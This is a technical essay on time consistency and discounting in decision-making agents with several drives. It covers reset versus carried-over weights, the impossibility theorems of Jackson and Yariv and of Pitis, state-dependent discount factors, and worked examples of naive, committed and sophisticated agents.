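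The table shows the two rules for drives with equal initial weights and factors of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Date | Weight at age 0 | Weight at age 1, reset | Reset weight ÷ age-0 weight | Weight at age 1, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.43 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.700 | 1.32 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.530 | 1.24 | 0.427 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.195 | 1.11 | 0.175 |

Reset weights fail the test because the fourth column is not constant. The column also shows where to look for a reversal. At age 0, a reward of 7.3 on date 1 is worth 5.11 and a reward of 10 on date 2 is worth 5.30, so the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. At age 1, the same rewards are worth 7.3 and 7.0, so the agent takes the smaller reward.

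Carried-over weights are also the only weights that make the sum time-consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, an earlier version of their 2018 article, prove this for a group whose members have different discount factors. Today's plan gives member i's value from tomorrow onwards the weight wᵢγᵢ, while tomorrow's decision uses whatever weight the member then has. The plan and the decision rank all possible streams the same way only if tomorrow's weights are proportional to wᵢγᵢ. Repeating this argument for each later step shows that the weights at time t must be proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ.

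Whether carried-over weights keep shifting towards the patient drive depends partly on the date from which the agent measures value. Millner and Heal show that the same preferences arise if the weights stay fixed and each member measures lifetime value from one starting date. Past rewards then enter the total, but they don't affect the choice because nobody can change them.

If the drives value different things, the test must also require the weights for all of those things to scale by the same factor. Suppose again that the 0.5 drive values only food and the 0.9 drive only money, and that the agent uses reset weights. With each step, its weights for all future food double, and its weights for all future money grow by a factor of 1.11. Each list of weights is a rescaled copy of the earlier one, so the agent passes the test for food alone and for money alone. But the two-option argument also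 applies to a choice between food on one date and money on another, so the agent fails the full test because the two factors differ. An agent with carried-over weights passes because the factor is 1 for both.

### Uncertainty about a constant risk

A *Bayesian* agent, which revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, can have the same discount curve as a sum of drives and still keep to its plans. One example is an animal that doesn't know how likely a rival is to steal its food. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, observes that experimental subjects discount as if the *hazard rate*, the chance of losing a reward per unit of time, fell as the delay grew. An agent that is unsure of a constant hazard rate should discount the same way, because the longer a reward has survived, the more likely it is that its rate is low.

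Let γᵢ be the chance of surviving one step under hypothesis i, and let wᵢ be that hypothesis's initial probability. If the reward is still there after t steps, the hypothesis's new probability is proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ by Bayes' rule. These new probabilities are the carried-over weights, so the agent passes the test.

If a hyperbolic agent starts with the discount function 1/(1 + kt), then after surviving τ steps it discounts by 1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + kτ). For k = 1, a reward one day away is initially worth half as much as an immediate one. After nine days without a loss, k′ is 0.1 and a reward one day away is worth 91 per cent as much as an immediate one. A hyperbolic agent that still discounted it by half would be ignoring the information from those nine days.

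The nine days would carry no information if the risk were drawn afresh each day, say 50 per cent or 10 per cent with equal chances. The reward would then survive each day with probability 0.7 whatever had happened before, so the discount curve would be the exponential 0.7ᵗ and the weights could stay the same. If the risk persists, the curve is hyperbolic or something like it, and the weights must change. The agent is time-consistent in both cases.

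A day without a raid is evidence about the risk of raids, but it gives an agent with several drives no reason to change their weights, because it doesn't show how much the long-range drive should count. We can calculate which weights would make the agent keep to its plans, but adopting them requires a separate argument.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv argue that no cleverer rule than a weighted sum can avoid the problem with fixed weights. They consider a group whose members all experience the same stream of consumption, but each have their own discount factor and their own way of valuing consumption at a given moment. A planner ranks the streams and must respect *unanimity*, so that if every member prefers one stream to another, the planner does too. Jackson and Yariv call the planner time-consistent if adding the same first day of consumption to the start of two streams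 never changes their ranking, and periods in which the two streams are identical never affect it. They conclude that a time-consistent planner who respects unanimity, and whose utility function is smooth enough, must follow the preferences of a single member or of several who share a discount factor.

The proof starts from a theorem that the economist Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960, by which such a planner must discount exponentially with one factor. Call it γ_P. Jackson and Yariv then show that if γ_P is not the discount factor of any member, everyone can prefer a change that the planner rejects. Starting from constant consumption, make the following small change, measured in units of value at the time:

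- add 1 − g on the first date
- take away 2/γ_P on the second date
- add 1/γ_P² on the third date

For a member with discount factor γᵢ, the change is worth (1 − γᵢ/γ_P)² − g. The square is positive for every member whose factor differs from γ_P, so all of those members gain if g is small enough. The planner's discount factor is γ_P, so its square is zero and the change is worth −g.

A planner for the household of Constantine, whose discount factor is 0.5, and Patience, whose factor is 0.8, might use the average, 0.65. Setting g to 0.03 adds 0.97 to consumption today, subtracts 3.08 tomorrow and adds 2.37 the day after. Constantine and Patience each gain about 0.02, but the planner calculates a loss of about 0.03. Constantine gains mostly from the extra consumption today, and Patience from the extra on the last day. At the planner's intermediate factor, tomorrow's loss outweighs both gains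 combined.

A similar argument shows that the planner must also value consumption at each moment as that member does. If all members have the same discount factor, the planner can use that factor and average their valuations. Even if their discount factors differ, the planner can use the average discount factor without going against a unanimous preference when there are only two dates, or when each option is a single reward on a single date. The choices between two single rewards that dominate the literature on preference reversals therefore don't contain the conflict the proof relies on, which requires streams with gains and losses on at least three dates.

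Jackson and Yariv also prove a kind of converse. Suppose the planner and all members value consumption at each moment in the same way, over an unlimited range, and the planner may give each date any weight. If the planner respects unanimity, its date weights must come from adding up the members' discounted values, with no member counted negatively. A planner that used a hyperbolic curve, or any other present-biased curve that is not a sum of the members' exponentials, would sometimes reject what every member wants.

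Voting doesn't help either. In one example, three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare three streams. Stream A gives the same amount on each of three dates. Compared with A, stream B gives 1 more, 6 less and 6 more on the three dates, and stream C gives 2 more, 6 less and 3 more.

| Voter's discount factor | Value of B relative to A | Value of C relative to A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
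| 0 | +1 | +2 | C, B, A |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | A, C, B |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | B, A, C |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting has such cycles whenever there are at least three voters and no majority shares a discount factor, as long as the voters share the same utility function for consumption at each moment and the choice of streams is unrestricted.

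Stéphane Zuber had obtained a related result for a different kind of group. In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), he shows that a planner who respects unanimous preferences can ignore the past and still be time-consistent only if the members' utilities are additive and the planner uses a linear combination of them. If the planner's preferences must also be stationary, all members need the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv explain that Zuber's members can each have their own stream of consumption, while theirs share at least some of it. Private streams give a planner more comparisons to get right, which makes an impossibility easier to prove. Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies a version of Zuber's, but not the other way around. An agent with one drive for food and one for money is closer to Zuber's setting, and an agent whose drives all value the same reward is closer to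 Jackson and Yariv's.

### Pitis's theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves an impossibility for reinforcement learning. Here outcomes may be random, and the drives may reward different things. The options are *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis uses four axioms:

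1. *Expected utility.* Each drive ranks lotteries over prospects by their expected value, as does the agent as a whole. (Formally, the ranking is asymmetric, negatively transitive, independent of unrealized alternatives and continuous in the probabilities.)
2. *Dynamic consistency.* The agent prefers "this action, then policy A" to "this action, then policy B" exactly when it prefers A to B in the situation that the action leads to. Each drive meets the same condition.
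3. *Pareto indifference.* If every drive is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
4. *Technical conditions.* The rule for combining drives works for any set of drives, and each drive can make a difference to the result.

No rule satisfies all four. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, axioms 1 and 3 make the agent's value a weighted sum of the drives' values, apart from a constant, with the same weights in every state. By axioms 1 and 2, the agent's value also obeys a Bellman equation, V = R + γV′, with a discount factor of its own. Call it γ_Σ. (Pitis lets discount factors vary with the state and action, but the theorem covers constant ones too.)

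The conflict appears when the agent compares two plans that begin with the same action. The reward of the first step is the same under both, so it cancels. Let x₁ be the difference between the two continuations in drive 1's value, measured from the next step, and let x₂ be the difference for drive 2. There are two ways to work out the difference for the whole agent. Discounting each drive separately and then adding up gives w₁γ₁x₁ + w₂γ₂x₂. Adding up first and then discounting at the agent's own factor gives γ_Σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The results must agree:

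w₁γ₁x₁ + w₂γ₂x₂ = γ_Σw₁x₁ + γ_Σw₂x₂

We can choose continuations so that drive 2 is indifferent between them and drive 1 is not. Then x₂ = 0, and the equation reduces to w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ. By axiom 4, w₁ isn't zero, so γ₁ = γ_Σ. Similarly, choosing continuations so that only drive 1 is indifferent between them gives γ₂ = γ_Σ. The drives must therefore have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that the rule work for any set of drives.

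With lotteries over policies, there are always two continuations that one drive values equally and the other does not. Suppose drive 1 values three policies at 1, 0 and −1, and drive 2 values them at −1, 0 and 3. Drive 1 values an even chance of the first or third policy at 0, the same as the second policy, but drive 2 values it at 1. Drive 2 values a three-quarters chance of the first and a one-quarter chance of the third at 0, again the same as the second policy, but drive 1 values it at 0.5.

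This proof needs less agreement than Jackson and Yariv's. It uses only cases in which the drives are indifferent, so it applies even if the agent gives some drive a negative weight. Axiom 4 excludes an agent that follows one drive and ignores the rest, a case Jackson and Yariv allow as an exception.

Reset weights satisfy every axiom except dynamic consistency. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Each day of play is worth 0.5 to a drive with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3 to a drive with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing today and working every day after is worth 3.2 in total, while working from the start is worth 3.0. But the agent faces the same choice every day, so it always plays, which is worth only 1.0 in total.

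### What the theorems assume about later preferences

Carried-over weights seem to be a counterexample to Jackson and Yariv's result. They respect unanimous preferences because every drive's weight stays positive, and they pass Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency.

Millner and Heal trace the disagreement to the definition of time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's planner ranks two streams that start now, then ranks the same two streams starting a day later, and makes both judgements today. This tests stationarity, which implies time consistency only if preferences are also time-invariant. The proof shows that a planner who gives weight to several discount factors can't have stationary preferences. Such a planner can still have time-invariant or time-consistent preferences, but not both. Jackson and Yariv come close to this distinction in a footnote, where they call the two ideas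 of consistency "similar" when agents evaluate streams in the same way in each period.

The objection seems right, and it changes what the theorem means for an agent with several drives. Each of the simple rules gives up something different:

| Rule | Respects unanimity | More than one drive counts | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset weights | yes | yes | yes | no |
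| Carried-over weights | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One average discount factor | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Follow a single drive | yes | no | yes | yes |

When the agent made its plan, it took account of the short-range drive's preferences about every date. That answers the objection that carried-over weights only postpone the dominance of a single drive, even though the short-range drive's share falls to 0.3 per cent after ten steps in the example with factors of 0.5 and 0.9.

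The same distinction limits what Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment shows. They asked 60 subjects to choose payments for other people, who had been assigned different discount factors. Tokens of three colours stood for three dates. Three-quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and only one subject counted as time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that every choice was a one-off, a weakness that Halevy avoids by repeating his questions. A subject might compare 105 tokens on the first date with 160 on the second, and then the same amounts one date later, but never had to reconsider after a date had passed. The experiment is good evidence against stationarity but little evidence of whether the subjects would have kept to a plan.

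Millner and Heal find some support for carried-over weights in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. A single discount factor for the whole household fitted the data badly, but weights that changed in this way could explain much of the spending behaviour.

### Whether the objection applies to Pitis

Pitis's second axiom looks like real time consistency because it compares the agent's preferences before and after an action, but it applies to an agent that has something very like time invariance built in. The agent has only one ranking of prospects, and a prospect contains a state and a policy but no history, so when the agent arrives in the next state, it must judge what follows as if it had started there.

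The assumption enters the proof where the weights w₁ and w₂ appear on both sides of the equation. The left side uses the agent's weights before the action and the right side uses its weights afterwards. If the later weights may differ, call them w₁′ and w₂′. The same argument then gives w₁γ₁ = γ_Σw₁′ and w₂γ₂ = γ_Σw₂′, which no longer force the discount factors to be equal. Dividing one equation by the other gives

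w₂′/w₁′ = w₂γ₂/(w₁γ₁)

These are the carried-over weights again.

So the objection applies to the impossibility theorem, but Pitis had already identified the assumption, and he draws from it the conclusion stated in his paper's title. He notes that the axioms don't mention history and that the assumption enters through the choice of what to compare. He solves this by letting the weights depend on history, which makes the combined reward non-Markovian even though each drive's own reward is Markovian. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups must be time-inconsistent, whereas Pitis concludes that a consistent agent needs a memory. Pitis's conclusion holds despite the objection, because an agent gives up time invariance by remembering how far the weights have moved.

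Adding the date to the state would not be enough to solve the problem. Axiom 1 also covers lotteries over prospects that start in different states, so the agent would have to compare starting on day 1 with starting on day 10. Under Harsanyi's theorem, each drive would then again have a single weight for all states. Pitis therefore also gives up comparisons between prospects with different histories.

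### Which property a group should keep

Even when time consistency is possible, it may not be worth the loss of time invariance. Millner and Heal think that depends on whether the same people are present throughout. In one of their examples, identical twins inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share in ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner returning then would ignore the past and divide what is left equally, taking some of Bertha's savings to give to Ada. Millner and Heal expect that most people would find this unfair and would want the planner to keep to the first division.

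Their other example is a country with enough oil to last for generations. In each period, the citizens alive at the time decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much future generations matter. Millner and Heal expect time-invariant preferences in this case, since each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh. They present this as a prediction of how such groups behave, not a defence of it.

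An agent's drives are more like the twins in that the same drives are present from beginning to end. But the comparison is imperfect, because much of the example's force comes from the fact that Ada can be held responsible for her spending. It is less clear that a short-range drive should forfeit anything because the agent acted on it yesterday.

Some economists keep stationarity and weaken the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, while others keep that requirement and look for time-consistent rules. *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem* (2025), by Yves Sprumont, cites Millner and Heal's 2018 article and, judging by its title, belongs to the second group.

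## Discount factors that depend on the state

An agent with several drives abandons its plans because the drives discount the same step differently. A single drive can also discount some steps more than others, for instance by multiplying later value by 0.9 when the agent leaves one state and by 0.5 when it leaves another. This causes no inconsistency as long as each factor is tied to a state and not to a delay from the present.

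Discount factors can depend on the state because some steps take longer than others. Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Mixed Criteria* that such factors appear when someone converts a model whose actions last for varying periods into an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.9 per day and travels from Road to Town to Camp. The trip from Road to Town takes a day, so the factor at Road is 0.9. The trip from Town to Camp takes about six and a half days, so the factor at Town is 0.5. Waiting one step at Camp takes about two days, so the factor there is 0.8. The agent can collect one of three rewards: 10 in Town, 18 on reaching Camp, or 20 after waiting a step there. It values a reward by multiplying the reward's size by every factor along the path to it.

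| Reward | Value from Road | Value from Town | Value from Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in Town | 9.0 | 10 | – |
| 18 on reaching Camp | 8.1 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 after waiting at Camp | 7.2 | 8 | 16 |

On the Road, the agent plans to take the 10, and in Town it still prefers the 10. If it ends up in Camp anyway, it prefers the 18 to the 20, as it did from the start. Reaching Town removes the factor of 0.9 from every remaining value, and reaching Camp removes the 0.5. Each column is therefore a rescaled copy of the one before, as Lattimore and Hutter's test requires. If the route branches, different paths have different products of discount factors, but all paths through Town share the factor that is removed when the agent gets there.

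Now suppose the agent attaches the same three factors to delays, so that it always discounts the next step by 0.9, the one after by 0.5 and the third by 0.8. From the Road, its values are the same as in the table and it plans to take the 10. But in Town, Camp is only one step away, so the 18 is worth 16.2 and the agent travels on. The two agents have identical discount curves at the start, but only the second reverses its preference.

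Modelling frameworks don't always separate the two cases. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) represents decision problems as networks of causal variables and lets the discount factor be a variable with its own equation. Its examples include both a factor that depends on the state and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where the factor depends on how far away the decision is. Even in this framework, an agent whose quasi-hyperbolic discounting restarts at every decision will overturn its plans.

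### The generalized Bellman equation

With a factor that depends on the state and action, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and V(s′) is the expected value of the next state under the policy the agent then follows. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives this equation from seven axioms about rational preference, without assuming that the agent discounts. The agent ranks prospects without regard to the date or earlier history, as in his later impossibility theorem.

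The later theorem uses five of the same axioms: the four conditions for expected utility, and dynamic consistency. The other two are:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* If two policies lead to exactly the same behaviour from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there. What a policy prescribes for situations that can't arise makes no difference.
- *Horizon continuity.* Following policy A for n steps and then switching to policy B has a value that approaches the value of following A forever as n grows.

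The equation follows from the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency. For any state s and action a, the agent has one utility function before the action and another after it. Both rank all the policies the agent could follow after the action, and all lotteries over those policies. Dynamic consistency requires the two rankings to agree. Two expected-utility functions that rank every lottery the same way can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so the earlier value must equal a constant, R(s, a), plus the later value multiplied by a positive factor, γ(s, a). The argument doesn't require γ(s, a) to be the same in every state, or even to be below 1.

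To show that a fixed discount factor can be too restrictive, Pitis describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Walking forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. Immediately jumping down to the low path, one level per step, is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path. Delaying the first jump by a step lowers these two values to 70 and 60.

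No single discount factor fits these values, even though they look reasonable. The delayed jumps imply a reward of 70 − 80γ for a step on the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step on the high path. Dividing each by 1 − γ gives the value of staying on that path forever, which comes out 10 higher for the middle path whatever γ is, when it should be 50 lower. The generalized equation fits all the values with a factor of 0.875 for staying on the middle path, 0.5 for staying on the high path and 0.9 for everything else.

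The extra freedom matters less for an agent that always acts optimally. Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function preserves the best policy and the value of taking any action and then following that policy. On the cliff, an agent with γ = 0.9 and suitable rewards would jump down at once, just as the original agent does. The two agents disagree about whether walking forever on the high path is better than walking forever on the middle one, but both plans are inferior to jumping, so the disagreement could matter if something prevented them from jumping.

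### Describing tasks through the discount factor

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets the discount factor depend on the whole transition, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. Designers often want several tasks in one environment, and they can use this discount factor to mark where each task ends.

In one example, an agent moves along a row of three states and receives a reward of −1 per step. Moving right from the third state completes the task and returns the agent to the first state. White gives that transition a discount factor of 0 and every other transition a factor of 1. Always moving right then has a value of −3 from the first state, −2 from the second and −1 from the third, and no artificial final state is needed. If every transition into the first state had a factor of 0, the values would be wrong, because stepping left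 from the second state would also be treated as completing the task.

A taxi simulation shows how much the choice of factor can matter. The taxi receives a penalty of 1 for most steps and an extra penalty for turning, and turns are penalized twice as heavily when a passenger is aboard. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi ignores everything afterwards, arrives facing the wrong way and finishes with a total of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it partly accounts for the later turns and finishes with −7.7. When White instead sets the factor to 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger inside, the taxi keeps returning there to cut off its future penalties and never delivers anyone. It still isn't time-inconsistent, since it plans to return and does so.

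The generalized equation does not quite cover a factor that depends on the next state when that state is random. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and the factors are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y. One policy earns 10 in x and nothing in y, while another earns nothing in x and 20 in y. Before acting, the agent values them at 4.5 and 1. If it had to choose again after acting but before learning where it had landed, it would value them at 5 and 10. This reversal breaks the dynamic consistency axiom, but it never affects what an agent does if the agent sees its new state before choosing again, because its preferences about what to do in each state are the same before and after it arrives.

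Discount factors can also depend on the date. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, combine date-dependent and transition-dependent factors, and compare them to the different interest rates that investors apply to bond payments due at different times. They prove that two policies that agree from some date onwards have the same values from that date, whatever came before. They use "time consistency" to mean that the best action in a given state stays the same at every date, and their setting doesn't assume this. An agent whose best action varies with the date can still plan for the changes and keep to the plan, so it is time-consistent in the usual economic sense.

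### When values stay finite

With a fixed discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards, the total value is always finite. With variable factors, some can equal or exceed 1 as long as others are low enough to keep the total finite. White allows factors up to 1 and assumes that the agent's policy keeps visiting the states and reaches at least one transition with a factor below 1.

Economists often want factors above 1 for short periods. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, cite a model of government spending in which the factor starts at 1.02 and drops permanently below 1 at some random time. In each period, the high factor persists with a probability of at most 0.82. Multiplying this probability by the factor gives at most about 0.84, so the expected weight on rewards still shrinks as they get more distant. It would grow if the probability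 were above about 0.98.

Stachurski and Zhang call the general condition *eventual discounting*. It requires that, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n discount factors is below 1 from every starting state. With finitely many states, we can check this using a matrix whose entries are each transition's probability times the discount factor of the state it leaves. Eventual discounting holds exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. An optimal policy then exists, and repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges to the right values, although a single application may increase the error. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) also uses an eigenvalue condition of this kind to obtain the correct value.

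An average factor below 1 is enough if the factors are independent from one step to the next, but not if high factors tend to follow each other. Stachurski and Zhang give an example in which the factor's logarithm changes slowly and averages −0.05 (a factor of about 0.95). With small random shocks, the long-run factor per step is 0.965. Doubling the size of the shocks raises it to 1.006, so the condition fails.

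Their theory covers only factors that the agent can't influence, such as those that depend on the state of the economy. If the agent can choose to remain in a state with a factor above 1, it may be able to collect unlimited value. Pitis rules this out through horizon continuity, which applies to every policy. In a variant of the cliff example, a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, but the agent slips to the middle path half the time, where its best plan is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies

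U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

so U is 182.5. The discounted rewards would grow without limit if the agent never slipped, but the probability of that is zero. Chen and Allen would exclude this case, because they require the products of the factors to have a bounded sum along every possible path, not just on average.

Meyer and Epstein derived the same equation earlier but concluded that no discount factor can exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of states and actions has a utility within fixed bounds. Repeating a step with a factor above 1 before some valuable outcome would eventually break those bounds. Pitis replies that many sequences can't happen, such as a chess player making the same opening move repeatedly, and that a rational agent needn't assign them any value. This seems right when the environment prevents the agent from repeating the step. But if the agent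 can repeat it at will, horizon continuity gives much the same limit as Meyer and Epstein's assumption.

### Learning the factor

A program can also learn how its discount factor should vary. The learned factor is often a tool for estimation rather than a statement of what the designer values, because a smaller factor makes the program rely less on uncertain estimates of later value. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to set a factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

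A network that learns discount factors by minimizing prediction error can reduce that error by shrinking the factor everywhere. The error is the gap between the program's value for a state and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The factor is part of that target, so changing it changes the error. In a simulated navigation task, factors learned this way fell to about 0.911 and barely varied between states. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the one-step estimate with a five-step estimate that uses a separate reference factor. The learned factors then averaged 0.971 and varied about fifteen times as much.

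The performance gains are uneven. On a simulated humanoid, the average reward rose from about 5,370 with a fixed factor of 0.99 to about 6,910, but a simpler rule that adapts one factor for all states achieved about four-fifths of that gain, reaching about 6,610. Adding the method to SAC, a standard learning algorithm, improved the reward on the navigation task by less than the variation between runs. Runs with a fixed factor equal to the learned average did worse on all three main tasks, which is better evidence that varying the factor between states helps. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at JD.com, also report more orders per user in a four-week trial of coupon recommendations with about a million of the company's users.

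Their convergence proof and the argument for time consistency both assume that each state's discount factor stays fixed. If training raised the factor for leaving Town from 0.5 to 0.6 while the agent was on the way to Town, the 18 in Camp would be worth 10.8 in Town, and the agent would no longer take the 10.

### Factors that depend on the drive

Several drives can safely share a factor that varies from state to state. If each drive satisfies the generalized equation with the same γ(s, a), then so does their weighted sum:

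w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂) + γ(s, a)(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

V₁′ and V₂′ are the drives' expected values from the next state. The sum behaves like one drive whose reward is the weighted sum of the rewards. Resetting the weights or carrying them over makes no difference, because every step changes them all in the same proportion. Pitis notes this exception to his 2023 impossibility theorem.

If the drives have different discount factors, the last term has no common factor, so the theorem applies unless the agent keeps a record of how the weights have shifted. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore treat sums with several discount factors as a separate class of problem from state-dependent discounting. They also cite a result by Shwartz that such sums can't, in general, be interpreted as problems with several time scales.

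The drives can sometimes share one state-dependent factor if each is active only in its own part of the environment. Suppose an agent is at a fork. One step left leads to the pantry, where the 0.5 drive gets food worth 10, and one step right leads to the office, where the 0.9 drive gets money worth 4. The agent can't come back. With equal weights, which we can leave out, going left is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and going right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A single factor gives the same values if γ(fork, left) = 0.5 and γ(fork, right) = 0.9.

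Adding one step before the fork breaks the equivalence. At the added step, the food is worth 2.5 and the money 3.24, so the agent plans to go right. At the fork, the food is worth 5 and the money 3.6, so it goes left. Walking to the fork is a single action, so the rewrite can give it only one discount factor, which multiplies both values. No positive factor can reverse their order, and a reward for the step would raise both equally. The rewrite is guaranteed to work only if, after each action, the agent's remaining choices affect a single drive or only drives with the same factor. The added step doesn't meet this condition because the choice at the fork affects two drives with different factors.

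The work-and-play agent from the impossibility theorem fails the same way, even if it can play only in a playground and work only in an office that it never leaves once it enters. Playing once before working raises the total from 3.00 to 3.20, but playing twice lowers it to 3.18. In the generalized equation, each extra round of play adds the same reward and multiplies the later value by the same factor γ, so the second round should change the total by γ times the first change of 0.20. The actual change is −0.02, which would require γ to be −0.1.

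An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 in the playground and 0.9 in the office would be time-consistent but would have different preferences. Playing once before work would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so this agent would go straight to work.

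## Predicting what the agent does

An agent with reset weights changes how it ranks its options from one day to the next, but its actions also depend on whether it foresees the change and whether it can prevent it. Pitis's example of an agent that chooses daily between work and play is simple enough to work through in every case.

### Four agents with the same preferences

The agent's play drive values a day of play at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while its work drive values a day of work at 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Nothing the agent does today limits what it can do tomorrow, so it can find its best plan by comparing play and work for each day separately.

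| Day | Value now of playing on that day | Value now of working on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.219 |

The best plan is to play on day 0 and work on every later day. Playing for n days and then working forever is worth 1 − 0.5ⁿ + 3 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 3.00 for n = 0, 3.20 for n = 1, 3.18 for n = 2, 3.06 for n = 3 and 2.91 for n = 4, and it continues to fall towards 1.00 as n grows.

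A naive agent faces the same table every day, so it always plays. Valued on day 0, always playing is worth only 1.00, though working on day 0 and playing forever after is worth even less, at 0.80. By its day 0 values, the agent should play on day 0 and work on every later day. On every day, it would also rather work forever from then on than play forever.

A committed agent binds its later selves to the plan, so it plays once, works from then on and gets the full 3.20. On each working day it would choose one more day of play if it could. An agent with carried-over weights also plays once and then works, but without being bound. On day 1 its weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so it values play at 0.25 and work at 0.27.

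Pitis doesn't analyse sophisticated agents, so the results for them below are calculated directly from his figures. A sophisticated agent needs a rule that its later selves will follow. A rule is an *equilibrium* among the successive selves if, whatever has happened so far, no self would gain by departing from it while the others follow it.

In the first case, the agent has no memory of its past actions. Its later selves then act the same way whether it works or plays today, so today's choice affects only today's reward. Playing gives 0.5 and working gives 0.3, so every self prefers to play. Playing every day is an equilibrium, because a self that worked for one day would get 0.80 instead of 1.00. It is the only equilibrium, because playing is better by 0.2 whatever a self expects its successors to do. The agent therefore behaves exactly like the naive one, even though it correctly predicts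 what its later selves will do.

With memory, the agent can follow the rule "work as long as I have never played, and play forever once I have". If the agent has never played, its current self gets 3.00 by working and 1.00 by playing, because playing once ends all later work. If it has played before, its current self gets 1.00 by playing and 0.80 by working for a day. Neither self gains by departing from the rule, so the rule is an equilibrium and the agent works every day.

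| Agent | What it does | Play drive's value | Work drive's value | Total on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plays every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Committed | plays once, then works | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Sophisticated, no memory | plays every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated, with memory, under the one-lapse rule | works every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Only the work drive loses value from re-planning. The play drive gets the most value when the agent never works, so the argument against the naive agent is that re-planning lowers the sum of the two drives' values, not that it harms both drives.

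### How far memory can help

An agent with memory has a better equilibrium than working every day, in which it plays on day 0 and applies the one-lapse rule from day 1. The self on day 0 then gets 3.20, and the later selves face the same choice between 3.00 and 1.00 as before. Memory can therefore achieve everything that commitment does in this problem.

It's doubtful that an agent could keep to such a rule, though. After a lapse, the rule requires every later self to play from then on, but all of them would be better off if they went back to work. If they can agree to forget the lapse, the threat of permanent play won't deter a self that is considering lapsing, because it knows the others won't carry it out.

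A milder penalty partly avoids this problem. Suppose the agent plays for three more days after a lapse and then returns to work. A self that lapses then gets four days of play followed by work, worth 2.91, which is less than 3.00. With only two extra days, the lapse would be worth 3.06 and the rule would fail. On the day after the lapse, three days of play followed by work are worth 3.06, so that day's self prefers the penalty to going straight back to work. But it would like to shorten the penalty to one day, and a self with no earlier lapses would like to make today an exception and start the rule tomorrow. If every self can do this, the agent goes back to playing every day.

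The rule also requires that the agent not know which day is the last. If it does know, it will play on that day whatever it has done before. Its choice on the previous day therefore has no later consequences, so it plays on that day too, and the same argument applies to each earlier day, back to day 0.

### The best plan for a committed agent

A stationary policy looks only at the current state, which never changes in the work-and-play problem, so it must treat every day alike. Randomizing doesn't help. An agent that plays with probability p each day gets a total of 3 − 2p, so it does best with p = 0 and falls 0.20 short of the best plan. Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) prove in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that, even with finitely many states and actions, there may be no stationary policy, randomized or not, that comes close to the optimum. For example, if play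 pays 1 with a discount factor of 0.01 and work pays 0.01 with a factor of 0.99, always playing and always working are each worth about 1, but playing once and then working is worth 1.99.

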